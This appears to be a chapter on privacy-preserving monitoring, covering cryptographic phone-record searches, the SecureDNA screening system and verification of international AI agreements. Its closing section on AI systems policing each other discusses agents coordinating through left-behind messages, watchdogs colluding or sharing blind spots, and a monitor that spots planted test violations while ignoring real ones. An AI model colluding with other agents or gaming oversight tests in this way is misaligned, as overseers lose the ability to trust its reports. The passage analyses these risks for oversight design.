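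A bomb-sniffing dog protects privacy only to the extent that it is accurate. Bombs are so rare that, as with Halperin's truth machine, even a small error rate would make most alarms false, and the owners of the wrongly flagged bags would lose their privacy. The dog's alerts are also less reliable than Garfinkel suggested. Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, found in 2011 that dogs often signaled a scent where their handlers wrongly believed there was one.

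Garfinkel's main example of a digital dog was a search for a bank robber. Police know that one person robbed three banks, and want to know whose phone was near all three. They have traditionally collected the records of every phone near each bank, which can expose tens of thousands of people. Cryptographers showed in 2014 that they could find the matching phones without collecting the rest. In one method, three phone companies each use their own secret key to scramble every number on all three lists, with a cipher that gives the same result whatever the order of scrambling. A number on all three lists then appears as the same scrambled value on each, and the companies jointly unscramble only those values.

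The police learn one or two names, and they cannot secretly run a second search, because all three companies have to take part. But they miss a robber who leaves his phone at home. They also need to know what pattern to look for, and someone preparing a first attack may not have left one. May expected this kind of mathematics to defeat tax collectors, but Garfinkel believed that Estonia's government had used a related method to find tax fraud by comparing companies' private accounts.

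In *Safe crime detection*, Trask (2017) proposed encrypted neural networks that would search people's data for signs of crime without revealing the data or the program's criteria. He tested a prototype on spam. Spam filters learn from millions of examples, but no comparable data exists on people preparing to destroy a city, and encrypting an inaccurate detector does not make it more accurate.

Trask, Garfinkel and others then set out a general theory. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, defined structured transparency as enforcing rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnologist, suggested the name. They divided the task into five parts and illustrated each with a letter:

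| Part | What it provides | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work backwards from the answer to private details | The writer leaves those details out |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature |
| Output verification | The recipient or an auditor can check that nobody tampered with the process | The wax seal |
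| Flow governance | Those with a stake control how others use the information | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows |

Ordinary monitoring usually reveals other information along with the useful fact. A street video that shows a suspect's location also shows everyone else on the street, and whoever receives a copy can use it for anything. If a trusted official watches the video and reports only the useful fact, somebody else must watch that official, who now knows everything the video shows. Trask and colleagues thought cryptography could end this regress by letting an auditor test a system without seeing the data in it.

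Unlike mutual transparency, this approach tries to let the watchers see very little. Trask and colleagues acknowledged that it works equally well for bad purposes. A government could use the phone search to find everyone who attended three meetings of a banned church. The search would protect the privacy of everyone except the church's members, so few people might object.

### Screening DNA orders

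Another way to avoid monitoring people is to monitor dangerous materials instead. In *Surveil things, not people*, Christiano (2018) feared that one person's share of the world's resources might become enough to destroy the world. Made-to-order DNA, for example, is worth monitoring because someone who can order the right sequences may be able to build a virus.

Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of hazards, but both the orders and the list need protection. An order may reveal a trade secret. The list could tell an attacker which viruses to build and which variants would escape detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, described SecureDNA, a free service that compares the two without revealing either. Its designers included Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, the R and S of RSA. It works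 like this:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into overlapping stretches. An order of 1,000 bases, the "letters" of DNA, contains 971 stretches of 30.
2. It turns each stretch into a number, disguises the number by raising it to a random power, and sends the result to several computers called keyservers.
3. Each keyserver raises what it receives to a secret power and sends back the answer.
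4. The company's software multiplies the answers together and removes the disguise. This gives a code for the stretch.
5. It sends the code to a database of codes that the curators of the list made from hazardous stretches in the same way. The database reports any match and returns a signed receipt for the check.

A small example can use only remainders after division by 23. Suppose a stretch becomes the number 3, the secret key is 7, and two keyservers use the powers 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The company's software picks 2 as its random power and sends both keyservers 3^2, or 9. The first keyserver computes 9^4 and returns the remainder, 6. The second computes 9^3 and returns 16. The software multiplies 6 by 16, which leaves 4, and then raises 4 to the power 6, which leaves 2. The sixth power undoes the squaring because 2 × 6 is 12 and the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so the twelfth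 power is the same as the first. The code is therefore 2, the same remainder as 3^7.

The keyservers received only 9, which almost any stretch could have produced with a different random power. The database received only 2, and it cannot recover the stretch from that without the key. In general, if M is the number for a stretch and k is the key, the code is M^k.

Each keyserver holds only a share of the key. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, but any two servers' shares reveal nothing about the key. The system regularly replaces the shares, so a thief would have to break into three servers between replacements to steal the key.

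The key is necessary because people can guess what is on the list. A coronavirus has about 30,000 bases and therefore about 30,000 stretches. If the codes used a public formula, anyone with a copy of the database could compute the codes for a whole virus in under a second and look them up. With a secret key, they have to query the keyservers for each stretch, and the keyservers limit how many queries a person can make.

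SecureDNA's method resembles one that Wagner (1996) sent to the cypherpunks' list. *Chaumian ecash without RSA* describes a version of Chaum's digital cash in which the bank raises a disguised number to a secret power k. Wagner disguised the number by multiplying it by a random factor, whereas SecureDNA raises it to a random power, but both methods yield a number raised to the power k. Wagner's purpose was to stop a bank from tracing its customers' spending. SecureDNA uses the same kind of blindness to make monitoring acceptable to companies that would not otherwise show anyone their orders.

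Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million bases of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It rejected 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. Baum and colleagues estimated that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. They thought $50,000 of central hardware would be enough to check all the DNA made in the world for five years. DNA screening would raise far fewer false alarms than Bostrom's Panopticon because it depends on a narrow question that a computer can answer exactly.

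Scientists who need dangerous sequences for research can get an electronic exemption from their institution's biosafety officer. The system notifies the head of the laboratory and the institution's lawyers each time someone uses an exemption to order a publicly listed hazard. A dishonest scientist in an approved laboratory could still place an order, but it would leave a record.

The developers published most of the code, so outsiders could check it. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that the keyservers and the database had no way to identify the company connecting to them. An attacker who tricked an honest company into connecting to a corrupt server could pose as that company, evade the limit on queries and start to uncover the list. The developers fixed the flaw in the next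 version. The discovery supports Nielsen's case for outside oversight. But the developers told Sherman and colleagues that they also relied partly on detecting unusual behavior, using code that the outsiders had not seen.

Outsiders cannot easily check SecureDNA's list of hazards. At present the system tells a company which public hazard its order matched. If the curators add secret entries, as Baum and colleagues hope to allow, someone could also add a harmless sequence to obstruct a competitor or an unpopular line of research. The foundation that runs SecureDNA issues the certificates and software updates, so a government that gained control of the foundation could change the rules for everyone.

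The system also misses a lot. Companies that screen voluntarily make an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, so an attacker could order from the others. Sherman and colleagues noted that he could also buy his own DNA synthesis machine for less than $50,000. The check doesn't catch stretches of DNA shorter than 30 bases. Baum and colleagues also expected protein-design software to eventually produce hazards unlike anything on any list.

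### Watching chips and data centers

Researchers have recently proposed similar checks on artificial intelligence. Governments might agree, for example, not to release a powerful model until they had tested whether it helped people make weapons. Each government would want to know that the others were complying, but would not want to let them copy its own models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways to check:

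- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices on the cables between chips, which intercept the data they exchange
- sensors that measure things like electricity use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

They thought better lie detectors might help with staff interviews but warned that people could abuse them, as readers of Halperin's novel had also warned. The interviews and whistleblower programs need little new technology, while much of the hardware does not exist yet.

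The sensors would work roughly like an audit. A company declares every large computing job it runs. Inspectors pick some at random, rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. They also use the electricity readings to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. If a company lies about 1% of its jobs and inspectors recheck 300, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. If it lies about one job in a million, the chance is 0.03%. Sampling therefore detects large violations, such as months of secret training, much more reliably than small ones.

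Inspectors could begin sooner with simpler methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting international inspectors install cameras in data centers to check that nobody moves or alters the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check.

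The newest work addresses trust between rivals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the traffic of a group of chips in a way both sides could rely on. The paper does not address which computing jobs an agreement should allow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing such checks on American chip exports first, since the checks could help enforce existing rules while governments learned what worked.

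The watchers here would be governments or an international body. They could watch one another because each side would inspect the monitoring devices before installation. This is closer to Brin's idea than Bostrom's tags are, but ordinary citizens would have to trust the inspectors. Baker and colleagues recognized that verification could concentrate power, and suggested requiring several parties to approve any enforcement the monitoring hardware could carry out.

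### Facilities and people

Watching a data center is much less intrusive than watching a person. No one lives there, and the owner can afford lawyers to deal with a false alarm. A large data center is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat. Monitoring data centers would meet much of Metzger's 1998 demand that surveillance start with the powerful.

The distinction is less clear when the chips are running a chatbot. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a device that records everything entering and leaving the chips could record those conversations. Baker and colleagues therefore wanted the checks to keep users' data confidential. If that protection failed, inspectors could read many people's private conversations even without cameras in their homes.

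The larger problem is that facilities need to be large only while dangerous capabilities require a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues limited their proposals to computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. They warned that a much lower threshold might intrude on consumer hardware, but admitted that a powerful model might be dangerous even if used on a small scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also leaves consumer graphics chips out of its survey of methods.

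Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and that better chips and methods halve the number every year. In ten years it would take about ten chips, and in fourteen years one. Governments could keep the limit at the same level of danger, but inspectors would then have to check offices and eventually bedrooms. Or governments could raise the limit along with the largest models, as Baker and colleagues do by defining it in terms of each year's leading chips. Inspectors would then still watch only a few large sites, but they would no longer detect the training of models with the original dangerous ability.

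The same thing could happen with DNA as machines spread from a few companies to ordinary laboratories and then to homes. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) feared "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. If someone found one that needed only common materials, governments could no longer prevent its use by watching a small set of facilities. Monitoring facilities is therefore best seen as a temporary measure that gives governments time to develop vaccines and other defenses. Whether they would have enough time depends on how fast the machines get cheaper.

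According to Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an article connected with Brin's latest book, the pause in genetic engineering that scientists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975 worked because the important people in the field were few, known and open about their work. The companies building the largest AI models are still few and known, so lawmakers have turned to making them more open. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws require openness from the powerful without exposing anyone else. But the companies write the plans and report their own incidents, and California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records, so it is easier for the public to find out what a company promised than what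 went wrong.

### Brin's plan for AI systems to watch one another

Brin doubted that people could keep up with AI systems well enough to supervise them. His essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argues that soon only other AI systems will be quick enough to catch them lying or cheating. His answer was "Sic them on each other", meaning that AI systems should be made to compete and to report one another's misdeeds. He expected them to keep one another in check as rival lawyers, companies and scientists do.

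In *AIlien Minds*, a book he has updated almost monthly to keep up with the field, Brin (2026) wanted to make each AI system identifiable, because one that can make endless copies of itself is hard to hold responsible. In *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), a Techstrong TV interview about the book, he called for every AI agent to have its own digital license and for "white hat" systems to fight the bad ones on people's behalf. Brin (2026) also proposed that AI systems criticize one another's worthiness and that only the very best earn the right to call themselves "I".

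The plan has an advantage over mutual transparency among people because software can read millions of records, while citizens have limited time to watch officials and often do not understand what they see. Licenses would help the software trace who did what, but they would not cover agents whose owners never applied for one. Somebody would also have to decide which agents should lose their licenses.

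Its main weakness is that the systems might cooperate instead of policing each other. Schneier (2026) reported on tests in which several AI agents worked on the same challenge. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The episode shows that agents can find ways to work together without anyone arranging it, but not that AI watchdogs would collude, since nobody had told these agents to police one another.

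Systems can also fail together without agreeing to. Suppose three watchdogs each miss 10% of serious violations. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of violations will get past all three. If they have the same blind spot, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data, 10% will. Brin (2026) wanted enough different types of AI to check one another and prevent any from becoming a monolith. Different names and licenses will not achieve this if a few companies build all the systems in much the same way.

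Human rivals have colluded too, as Brin complained in 1996 about corporate directors, but outsiders could understand what the directors were doing, and employees could leak their secrets. If AI systems become as hard to follow as Brin expects, people may not be able to tell whether AI watchdogs that report no violations are being honest or have agreed to keep quiet. People could test the watchdogs by planting violations, but a watchdog that recognized the test could report the planted violation and keep ignoring real ones.
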